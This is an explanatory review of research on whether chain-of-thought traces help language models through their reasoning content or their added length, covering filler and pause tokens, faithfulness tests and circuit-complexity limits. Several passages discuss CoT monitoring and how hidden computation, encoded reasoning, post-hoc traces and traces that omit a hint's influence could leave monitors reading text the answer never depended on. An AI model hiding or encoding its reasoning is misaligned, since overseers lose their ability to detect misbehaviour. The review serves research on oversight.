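# Separating the Content and Length Contributions of Reasoning Traces

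## What a reasoning trace adds to a model

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed large models a few worked solutions and then asked new questions. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, traces more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models.

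Researchers still dispute why reasoning traces help. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) sets out two rival hypotheses. The first is that a trace helps through its content, meaning the facts, operations and intermediate values that the model can use when it answers. The second is that a trace helps mainly because more tokens give the model more computation before it must commit to an answer, and the words matter much less.

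The dispute matters for CoT monitoring, a method of oversight in which a person or another model reads reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which an automated system reads the trace and flags suspicious interactions, which developers can then block or review. If a model reaches its answers through the steps it writes, a monitor is reading something the answer depended on. If the words mostly provide room to compute, hidden computation may determine the answer, and nobody can read that computation from the text of the trace.

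### How a model reads its own text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces the next token by running the network once through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. It then appends that token to the text and runs again. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and computes a new one. A text of K tokens therefore has K vectors at every layer.

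Attention is the part of each layer that lets one token's vector draw on the others. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and mixes in more of a token's value the better its key matches. Because attention never draws on later tokens, a token's keys and values stay the same as new tokens are added. Software can therefore keep each layer's keys and values in memory, in a store called the KV cache, and reuse them at each new step. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a documentation page for a widely used model library, explains this process.

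Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache* gives a small example. When the model processes the prompt "Time flies", it stores a key and a value for each of the two words at every layer. Suppose it picks "fast" as the next word. On the next pass, it needs to process only "fast", which attends to the two stored pairs and its own new pair. The model stores the new pair as well, and predicts the word after "fast" using all three pairs at each layer.

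In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, an immediate answer to a 50-token question can draw on 50 pairs at each layer, or 3,000 in all. After a 200-token trace, the answer can draw on 250 pairs at each layer, or 15,000 in all. The count would be the same if the trace were 200 tokens of dots instead of a worked solution.

Information in this store can only move upward through the layers. If a partial result forms in layer 40 at one position, later positions can use it from layer 41 upwards, but not in their first 40 layers. Writing the result down gets around this, because the new token enters the network at the bottom and passes through every layer. Korbak and colleagues point out that the trace is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Filler that an experimenter supplies doesn't carry results back this way, so it can only help with work the model can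 do in parallel, not with a long series of dependent steps.

### What the extra tokens could be doing

The most natural account is that a trace carries intermediate results forward as text. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication and on finding the best path through a grid of numbers. Without a trace, the model had difficulty multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones, but with a trace it was nearly perfect. When they trained the model on multiplication traces stripped of everything except numbers and symbols, accuracy stayed about as high and in some cases rose.

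They also changed single values in the middle of a trace. When they replaced a carried 2 with a 4 in one multiplication, the model used the wrong carry in its later arithmetic, as a program would use a changed variable, and wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451. But when a step multiplied a number by 1, the model tended to copy the number and ignore the altered carry, so a trace can contain a value that the model does not use. These results also come from a model trained specifically for these tasks, in which every intermediate value is easy to identify.

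Another account is that a trace helps by adding positions. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think before you speak* that a transformer produces token K + 1 by manipulating K vectors per layer, which may not be enough for the question. Adding M dummy tokens gives it K + M vectors before it answers. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with these "pause" tokens and saw gains on eight of nine tasks, but only when the pauses were present in both the initial training and the later fine-tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by one percentage point, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

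The experiments on off-the-shelf models use filler tokens, which carry no information about the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) uses the same fixed sequence for every question, so the sequence cannot indicate any particular answer. Filler uplift is the model's accuracy with filler tokens minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately.

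Added text may also act as a cue that changes the model's format or manner. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mention the possibility that careful-looking prose prompts a model to imitate a more careful writer, whatever the steps say. Even meaningless text can have an effect. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a long run of symbols such as slashes between the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the question. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one 7-billion-parameter maths model rose from 72.3% to 74.6%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 41.8% to 42.1%. The model cannot have been working on the problem at the slashes, because its internal states there depend only on the text up to that point and the question came later. Shi and colleagues trace the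 gain to a general shift in the network's first layer that leaves fewer activations near zero. They got a similar improvement by making that shift directly, without the slashes.

It is unclear how widely this explanation applies. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found no uplift on its own tasks when the filler came before the question, only when it came between the question and the answer. Cues can also lower accuracy. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on four-digit multiplication, but using lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler brought its score close to zero, because the model dropped its short answer format and began to write at length. A change in accuracy after adding filler therefore combines at least two effects, the extra room for computation and a change in the model's behaviour.

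Wei and colleagues tested each of these ideas with a control in 2022. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is itself the hard part. In the second, the model wrote a row of dots and did about as well as with no trace. In the third, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, so the prompt could still help it recall relevant knowledge but the answer could not use the steps. This also made almost no difference. The results favour intermediate content as the explanation, at least for the models of that year. But the dots were a weak test of length, because their number matched the characters in the equation, which is generally much shorter than a full worked solution.

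### Why content and computation come together

The text of a generated reasoning trace stores the results of earlier forward passes. When a model working out 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 = 340", for example, it must first have computed or retrieved 340 inside a forward pass. Brauer and colleagues observed this in DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model. They read its internal states while it solved systems of equations in writing, and found that each intermediate value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

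*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a trace as hidden computation made external, in a sequence of tokens that later passes can read or ignore. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes a log, which records what a process has done, from a state, which holds what the process needs to continue. Many different computations can end in the same state, and the state need not include most of the work done in each pass. So the model can use the value "340" even if that value gives no clue to how the model got it.

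This makes the experiments hard to design. Replacing a 200-token trace with 200 dots keeps the number of positions the same, but it removes the words, the computation that went into writing them, and the internal states they left behind. Pasting in a solution from another source gives the model results it never computed, but it also gives the model extra positions, because the content has to be supplied as tokens and the model runs each one through all its layers.

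### Length and content in a two-by-two example

At best, we can compare conditions that differ mainly in one respect. The length effect is the change in accuracy from adding tokens while the reasoning content stays fixed, and the content effect is the change in accuracy from adding reasoning content while the number of tokens stays fixed. The figures below are invented to show how the two effects combine.

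| Invented accuracies | Few tokens | Many tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reasoning content | 40% (immediate answer) | 46% (filler only) |
| Reasoning content | 82% (the steps in few words) | 90% (full trace) |

The full trace scores 50 points higher than an immediate answer, and the share of that gain due to length depends on whether length or content is added first. If filler is added first, length contributes 46 − 40 = 6 points and content contributes 90 − 46 = 44. If content is added first, it contributes 82 − 40 = 42 points and length contributes 90 − 82 = 8. Length therefore accounts for 12% of the gain in one order and 16% in the other, and the data don't favor either order. Averaging the two orders is an accounting convention that gives 7 points to length and 43 to content.

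Here the gap is only 2 points, because length helps about as much with content as without it. With different invented figures, the gap could be far larger. If filler alone left accuracy at 40% and the steps in few words reached 60%, with the full trace still at 90%, length would add nothing before content was added and 30 points afterwards. The zero uplift from filler would be a true result, but it would be wrong to conclude that the length of the trace does not matter. The extra length might help only when the model has reasoning to do. In practice, the comparison in the left-hand column also does not completely separate content from length, since even the tersest steps take up some tokens.

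The top left cell, the no-trace baseline, is hard to measure. It is meant to show the model's accuracy when it must answer at once, with neither trace nor filler, but models do not reliably answer at once. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in writing. In their own tests of 29 open-weight models, the models gave long answers to a third of the GSM8K questions even when the request forbade any working "under any circumstances".

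The alternative is to force the answer by writing its opening words into the model's reply and cutting the model off a few tokens later. Ariel and colleagues allowed 16 tokens on most of their benchmarks. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for strong models. On MATH-500 questions, a trace raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and by 16.0 points over forced answers. On request, it had answered 79% of the questions at length. The forced baseline is also steadier. Its average on GSM8K stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under six wordings of the request. Forcing is still an intervention, and one model in the panel behaved oddly when the experimenters began its reply, but a baseline that already contains reasoning makes both content and length look less useful than they are.

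### Five ways to change a trace

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change the trace, or the space for it, and observe the effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues used the first four interventions in this table in one study. Token budgets became common later, with models trained to reason at length.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What it removes | What it is meant to keep |
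|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the trace after some step and asks for the answer | The later steps and their tokens | The earlier steps, word for word |
| Corruption | Puts a mistake into a step, sometimes letting the model continue from there | The correctness of that step | The steps before it, the format and roughly the length |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the trace | The exact wording | The meaning and order of the steps |
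| Matched-length filler | Puts dots or other empty tokens in place of the trace | All reasoning content | The number of tokens |
| Token budget | Limits or extends how much the model may write before answering | Under a limit, whatever the model would have written beyond it | The question and the model's own way of reasoning |

Truncating a reasoning trace removes both content and length. It is a good way to detect post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer internally before writing the trace, because that answer will stay the same when the later steps are removed. When the answer does change, truncation alone does not show whether the lost content or the lost length caused the change.

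Corrupting a trace comes closer to holding its length fixed, but many traces end by stating the answer, so an experimenter who alters the final line may only be measuring whether the model copies it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that, in open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, sensitivity to corruption tracked the position of the answer text rather than where the computation took place. The effect faded in the largest of these models.

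Paraphrasing a trace tests for encoded reasoning, which is information carried by the wording in a way no human reader would recognise. If the trace helps because of a hidden code in its punctuation or word choice, rewording it should remove the benefit. The test assumes that the rewriter doesn't drop or correct any steps.

Only matched-length filler is meant to isolate the effect of length, and the 46% in the example comes from it. However, filler can be unlike anything the model saw in training, so it may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the amount of computation available. A token budget avoids that problem because the model writes the trace itself, but a shorter trace also contains less content, so the budget changes both length and content.

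None of the five directly provides the 82% figure for the same reasoning in few words. An experimenter has to shorten a trace without losing a step to get it. Zhu and colleagues could delete the words around the numbers, because the numbers are nearly all that matters in long multiplication. It is harder to tell which words are essential to the reasoning in ordinary problems. Wang and Reid therefore have a model answer the same question many times and pair a shorter solution with a longer one that follows the same plan, without rewriting anything.

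## Four tests of a 2023 model: cutting, corrupting, blanking and rewording

Most later experiments on reasoning traces borrow from a 2023 study of a single model. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, wanted to know whether the model's traces were faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning matched the process that produced the answer. They couldn't observe that process directly, so they designed each test to rule out one way a trace could mislead a reader. They cut and corrupted traces to look for post-hoc reasoning, replaced them with ellipses to look for hidden computation, and paraphrased them to look for encoded reasoning.

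The model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic trained with human feedback. It answered questions from eight multiple-choice sets and wrote 100 traces for each question, with enough randomness that the traces differed. The traces were short by later standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

One algebra question asks what percentage of all "Huhulians" own at least four TVs, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2%, and chose D. The experimenters then asked for the single most likely answer, wrote the opening words of the reply themselves, and read off the probability the model gave to each letter. This let them swap in any altered trace and still get an answer in the same form.

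### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues called their truncation test early answering. They cut each trace after every sentence, so a four-sentence trace gave five versions, from an empty one to the full text. They asked the model for an answer after each version and recorded how often it matched its answer after the full trace.

They summarised the results with a score called the area over the curve. Let m(f) be the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction f of the trace. The score is the area between m(f) and 100%, which equals the average of 1 − m(f) as f goes from 0 to 1. A companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), approximates this area by joining the measured points with straight lines.

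Suppose that for some four-sentence traces the matching rate is 40% with no sentences, and 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% with one, two, three and four. These rates fall short of 100% by 60, 50, 40, 20 and 0 points. The average shortfalls over the four quarters of the trace are 55, 45, 30 and 10 points. Their mean is 35, so the score is 0.35. A score of 0 would mean that no cut changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues computed the area separately for each trace length and weighted the results by how common each length was.

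AQuA, the set of algebra problems that includes the Huhulian problem, scored 0.44. The full trace changed the model's answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, and the model's answer seldom matched its final one before the last two sentences of the trace. ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, scored 0.02.

But ARC Easy could not have scored much higher. The model was right about 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so both answers were correct, and therefore the same, at least 92% of the time. The low score mostly reflects how easy the questions were for this model.

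There are two reasons to be careful with the high scores too. A late change on AQuA could partly come from the model copying the answer from the final line. A trace that stops halfway is also strange text, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that a model may react to the strangeness as well as to the missing reasoning.

### Inserting a mistake

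For the corruption test, Lanham and colleagues took one sentence of a trace and had another model without the assistant training rewrite it with an error. They kept the sentences before it, dropped everything after it, and let the assistant continue from the error. They estimated that at least 80% of the errors were plausible.

In the Huhulian example, the rewritten sentence changed the share of TV owners with four or more sets from 24% to 20%. The model calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues present this as the model choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its final answer would have been the original D, and the experimenters would have recorded no change even though the model had used the mistaken figure in its calculation.

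*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out another reason why an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model may know the right answer and give it despite the mistake. Users would arguably want this, but under this test it counts as unfaithful reasoning. The model can also correct the mistake in its new continuation, in which case the answer may depend on the trace without changing. Models that reason at greater length have more room to make such corrections.

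The table gives the model's accuracy on each task and its area-over-the-curve score on both tests.

| Task | Type of question | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain (points) | Score, early answering | Score, inserted mistake |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
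| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

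The two tests rank the tasks in nearly the same order, with higher scores for inserted mistakes on every task. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and two separately generated traces for the same question sometimes reach different answers even without an inserted mistake.

### Relying on a trace without gaining from it

Lanham and colleagues concluded that how much the model relies on its traces has little to do with how much they improve its accuracy. The model relied most on its traces on AQuA, where they also helped most. But LogiQA has the second-highest score on both tests, and the traces raised accuracy there by only one point. On HellaSwag, the traces made the model less accurate, yet the early answering score is the same as on MMLU, where they helped. Across all eight tasks, the early answering scores and the accuracy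 gains correlate at about 0.7, but without AQuA the correlation is about −0.1.

Traces can change many answers with little effect on accuracy, because accuracy reflects only the net result. Suppose traces change 31 answers out of 100, correcting 16 wrong answers and spoiling 15 right ones. Accuracy rises by only one point, although nearly a third of the answers depended on the trace. A high score therefore shows that the trace changed answers, but not whether it improved them or how much of any accuracy gain came from the trace's content.

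Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a case where reliance on the trace rose and accuracy fell. They had a similar model split each question into subquestions and answer each one separately, without seeing the original question. The area score for truncation rose from 10.8 percentage points with ordinary traces to 20.5, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model relied on its traces for AQuA and LogiQA because it was poor at those tasks without them. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found support for this idea by asking the same questions in eight languages. They tested four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which know less in languages with little training text. On knowledge questions, such as medicine and world religions, changing one word of the trace to its opposite lowered the probability of the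 original answer for 4% of items in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models could apparently recall many answers in English but had to rely on the trace in Yoruba. On maths and logic questions, which models must work out in any language, the average effect of a mistake was about the same across languages. However, the Yoruba figure comes from a selected group of responses, because only 35% of the attempts in Yoruba produced a valid trace and answer, compared with 97% in English.

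### Larger models and their traces

If models rely on traces when they can't answer without them, larger models should rely on them less. Lanham and colleagues tested assistants with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they compared only the answers given with no trace and with the full trace. On seven of the eight tasks, adding the trace changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from traces, and probably couldn't use them.

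The experimenters also gave the models sums of 2 to 16 numbers to control the difficulty. The trace changed fewer answers in larger models and on easier sums. The experimenters concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three families of open models and found a flaw in the measure. Weak models often favour one letter whatever the question, and a model that always picks A will give the same answer with and without a trace. They corrected for this by dividing the matching rate by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. Much of the apparent post-hoc reasoning in small models then disappeared, though larger models in the Llama 2 family still relied less on their traces. But a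 linear fit on accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected measure across models and tasks (R² = 0.74). The measure may therefore capture little beyond how good a model is at the task, and it is hard to accept that a trace becomes less faithful just because the model is more often right.

How often a model changes its answer after a reasoning trace depends on more than its size. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared answers before and after the trace on commonsense, analytical and science questions. Ordinary assistants changed their answer 25% of the time, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length changed theirs 24% of the time. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs 65% of the time. The assistants and the distilled models both ranged from 7 to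 32 billion parameters, so something other than size must explain the difference between them, most likely their training.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added a false hint to some prompts, such as saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In some distilled models, the trace steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, so the answer depended on a trace that left out the reason for it.

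### Rewording the trace

In the paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. They didn't show this model the question, so that it wouldn't steer the text towards a correct answer. The assistant continued the trace from the reworded part and then answered. They didn't reword the whole trace, because the final sentences would have given the assistant the answer.

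Even a careful rewording can change the meaning a little. One trace, about what light and sound have in common, began by describing both as "forms of energy that travel in waves", which became "waves of energy". The rewording also changed the statement that sound waves travel through matter to the slightly stronger claim that they require it.

Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original accuracy on almost all tasks. Lanham and colleagues also checked how often the final answer stayed the same. If the wording encoded a message, rewording half the trace would break it, and the model would have to start again in its continuation. The rate of unchanged answers would then stay flat or fall as they reworded more sentences. It rose smoothly on most tasks, with slightly flatter stretches in the six-sentence traces for AQuA and LogiQA. This model's gains therefore did not noticeably depend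 on encoded reasoning.

The rewording test is reliable only if the rewriter preserves the reasoning. When Resck and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model to paraphrase traces, the paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as inserting a one-word mistake did, so they treated paraphrasing as another form of corruption. If a paraphrase lowers accuracy, it could have destroyed a code hidden in the wording or damaged the reasoning. A stricter version of the test retrains the model on paraphrased traces.

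### Checking the tests against known reasoning

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say how much weight each test deserved without knowing the model's real reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava created cases where they knew that reasoning, or had good reason to think they did. They edited a model's knowledge in two ways, mostly by putting new facts in the prompt. For example, one edit might make Berlin the capital of France and the other London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both versions of the model should answer no, but for different reasons. For each version, a good test should give a higher faithfulness score to the explanation that matches its edit. A test that scored at random would do so half the time.

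The tests covered two models and four kinds of question, which gave eight comparisons. No test did better than chance in all eight. Paraphrasing was the most reliable and clearly beat chance in five. On fact-checking questions, the filler test identified the right explanation 82% of the time for one model and only 28% of the time for the other.

Some of these failures may be due to the benchmark. On the analogy questions, the edited models assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one more than half the time, which suggests that the edits had not worked properly. Still, such large differences in results between two models of similar size are a reason not to rely on any single test.

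### Replacing the trace with ellipses

The filler test bears most directly on length. It developed from the dots-only control that Wei and colleagues had run the year before. In their experiments on GSM8K, Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.5% when it answered directly, 6.4% after dots and 14.3% after a trace. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone, the scores were 49.0%, 50.7% and 99.6%.

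Lanham and colleagues used more tasks and varied the amount of filler. Each filler token was a space followed by three periods. For each question, they started with no filler and added five tokens at a time, up to the length of the longest of its 100 traces. This fixed the main weakness of the earlier control, which used too few dots.

The ellipses did not raise accuracy on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the filler grew longer. Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why traces helped, and that the model was not using the extra tokens for useful unstated reasoning.

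Later researchers have often kept the ellipses but measured something else. *CASE* (2026) measures the share of answers that change when filler replaces the trace, whether or not accuracy changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the entire trace with a single ellipsis, because Zaman and Srivastava had found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. That removes nearly all the length along with the content, so it cannot isolate a length effect, though it may be a reasonable way to measure reliance on the trace.

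The original result is good evidence about one model and one kind of filler, but it doesn't show that length is unimportant. Lanham and colleagues themselves suggested that accuracy dropped because the model had not seen such text in training. They also gave the model no explanation of the ellipses, whereas Brauer and colleagues later told their models how many filler tokens to expect and included five examples in the prompt. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the result, since Wei and colleagues had prompted their models to produce the dots and still saw no benefit.

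The traces also produced little gain that length could explain. They added 15 points on AQuA but less than five on every other task, and they lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. If length had produced a fifth of each gain, ellipses would have added about 3 points on AQuA and less than 1 point elsewhere. The result therefore depends almost entirely on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

The traces were also short. The model's solution to the Huhulian problem is about forty words long, so matching its length gives the model few extra positions. A null result at that scale doesn't show what happens over thousands of tokens, and it doesn't rule out that extra length helps only alongside written reasoning.

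Finally, a 2023 model may have been unable to use filler. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a follow-up to Lanham's experiments, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. But *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a rise from 45% to 51% on competition maths for Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had already warned against extrapolating from the early failures to larger models. Those failures could reflect a limit on what any transformer can do with filler, or only what those models had learned.

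## Small transformers trained to compute over dots

The models that failed to benefit from filler in 2023 had not been trained to use it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers from scratch on tasks where extra positions should help. They compared answers given immediately, after filler, and after a written trace.

### Two puzzles that suit filler

In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum. The answer is yes for 01, 10, 73 and 27, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do their second digits. The written trace lists the sum of every pair, here 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The 90 comes from 73 and 27, and adding 10 to it gives 00.

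The model was a scaled-down Llama with four layers and 34 million parameters. In the filler condition, half of the ten million training examples contained written traces and half had dots instead. The number of dots was roughly the square of the number of inputs. With six inputs of three digits each, models learned the task with or without dots. With twelve inputs, the model using dots reached 100% accuracy, while the model that answered immediately reached only 66%, which is close to guessing, despite training for five times as long.

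In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs of numbers that add up to zero. A model can do this in one forward pass, so Pfau and colleagues made the task harder by shifting the numbers' digits and giving the key to the shift only after the last number. The model cannot use the key when it computes the vectors at the number positions, because the key comes later, but it can use the key at the filler positions, which come after it. The filler in this task repeated the disguised numbers with dots in between, so it contained more than dots but no new information.

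| Task | Immediate answer | Filler | Written trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3SUM, twelve inputs of three digits | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform, best of five runs | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

On 2SUM-Transform, the filler uplift is 14.9 points, and a written trace adds only 1.5 more. If we add length first, it accounts for about nine-tenths of the trace's benefit. The filler models also trained on written traces, while the immediate-answer models did not, which could explain some of the uplift. But mixing traces into the immediate-answer training for this task lowered accuracy.

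They also checked that the 3SUM model was using its dots. They froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. A model trained on an easier version of the task, which it could solve without dots, needed at most 2% of its dots for a perfect score.

### Why the dots needed written examples

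The same architecture failed when every training example had dots and none had a written trace. On lists of 14 inputs, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. In such training, the only useful feedback is one "True" or "False" at the end of each example. The model would have to discover from that alone that one dot should add the first and second inputs, another the first and third, and so on. Written traces provide a correct target at nearly every position, which is called dense supervision.

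The steps in the trace also had to be independent of each other. The sum of 73 and 27 depends only on the question, so a model that has learned to compute it before writing it down can do the same computation at a dot. Pfau and colleagues also tried a trace closer to how a person might work, in which the model finds the triples whose first digits add up to zero and checks the second digits only for those. Given 15, 75, 22 and 13, the triple 15, 75 and 22 passes on the first digit and fails on the second, while 75, 22 and 13 passes on both. Each second-digit check depends on the result of an earlier check, which the model has to read back from its own text.

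In eight of nine runs, models trained on these traces did no better with dots than without. The model in the ninth run did better, but it scored 93% with only a tenth of its dots, so it hardly relied on them. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary text teaches models to use filler, since most written reasoning proceeds in steps that depend on earlier ones.

Goyal and colleagues, however, got some benefit from pause tokens without any worked steps. They scattered pauses through a tenth of the positions in ordinary pretraining text and trained the model to predict only the real words. Their one-billion-parameter model gained the most on SQuAD (18 points), where it had to find an answer in a passage. It gained 8 points on commonsense questions and one point on GSM8K. A model pretrained with pauses but fine-tuned and tested without them had clear gains on only two tasks, so most of the benefit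 came from the pauses before the answer.

Accuracy on GSM8K was highest with ten pauses, and with fifty it fell back to the level without pauses. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra positions let the model attend to more parts of a passage separately, which would fit the large gain on SQuAD. The small gain in maths is harder to interpret, because a model that solves 8.5% of the problems may lack the skills that extra computation would support.

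A pause may also help by giving the prediction its own computation, even without adding positions. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) describes a pause that takes up no position and stores no key or value. In a one-billion-parameter model, it still lowered next-token prediction error compared with a closely matched control.

### Working side by side and working in sequence

Filler tokens add width, meaning computations that run in parallel, but not serial depth, the number of steps that must run one after another. A written trace adds serial depth because the model feeds each token back in. Goyal and colleagues put this depth at roughly M × L for a trace of M tokens in a model with L layers. In a 60-layer model, a 200-token trace allows up to 12,000 layers of computation in sequence, while 200 dots allow 60.

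Complexity theorists study this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that feed into one another. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose size grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The gates in these circuits compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, and each can take any number of inputs.

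3SUM is in TC0 because a circuit can check every triple in parallel, each with its own small group of gates, and combine the results with one large OR gate. The number of triples grows from 220 for twelve inputs to about 166 million for a thousand, but the circuit's depth stays the same.

A long sequence of permutations is different. In a task from *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), five objects start in slots A to E, and the model must apply a list of swaps. The order matters because swapping A with B and then B with C moves the object from A to C, while the reverse order moves it to B. A written trace can record the contents of all five slots after each swap, so each step needs only the latest state and the next swap.

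Some of this can be done in parallel, by merging neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement and then merging the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging, and longer lists take more. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that this problem is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If NC1 contains problems outside TC0, as theorists widely assume, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem at every length in one forward pass.

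A transformer without a trace stays within TC0, and filler doesn't remove this limit. Pfau and colleagues point out that the same proof works after adding a polynomial number of dots, because the circuit that simulates the model gets larger but no deeper.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Their proof assumes numbers with a constant number of bits and vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They also trained models on permutations and two other tasks that seem to require serial work. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote traces, but without traces they needed many layers or failed.

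### What padding can provably add

These results set an upper bound on what transformers can compute with filler, but don't establish whether they can reach it. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of blank tokens do reach it, solving exactly the problems in TC0.

The proof first writes a problem as a logical formula with k variables, each standing for any position in the input. For an input of n tokens, the model gets n^k blank tokens, one for every way of assigning positions to the variables. Each blank token evaluates the formula for its assignment, one layer at a time, and attention counts how many assignments make each part true. For 3SUM with twelve inputs of one token each, three variables would require 12³ = 1,728 blanks. The trained model used about 12²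 = 144, because an attention layer can search for the third input by itself.

The theorem applies to an idealised transformer. Each attention head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among positions that tie. Numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and each layer can select which parts of a vector to normalise. Ordinary attention can approximate the idealised attention for a given input length, but fails to as inputs get longer.

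Merrill and Sabharwal also considered looping, in which the model runs the same block of layers several times before it answers. If the number of loops grows as (log n)^d, a padded transformer solves exactly the problems in TC^d, the class whose circuits have depth proportional to (log n)^d. Setting d = 1 is enough for the swaps. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary, with padding adding workspace and looping adding sequential depth.

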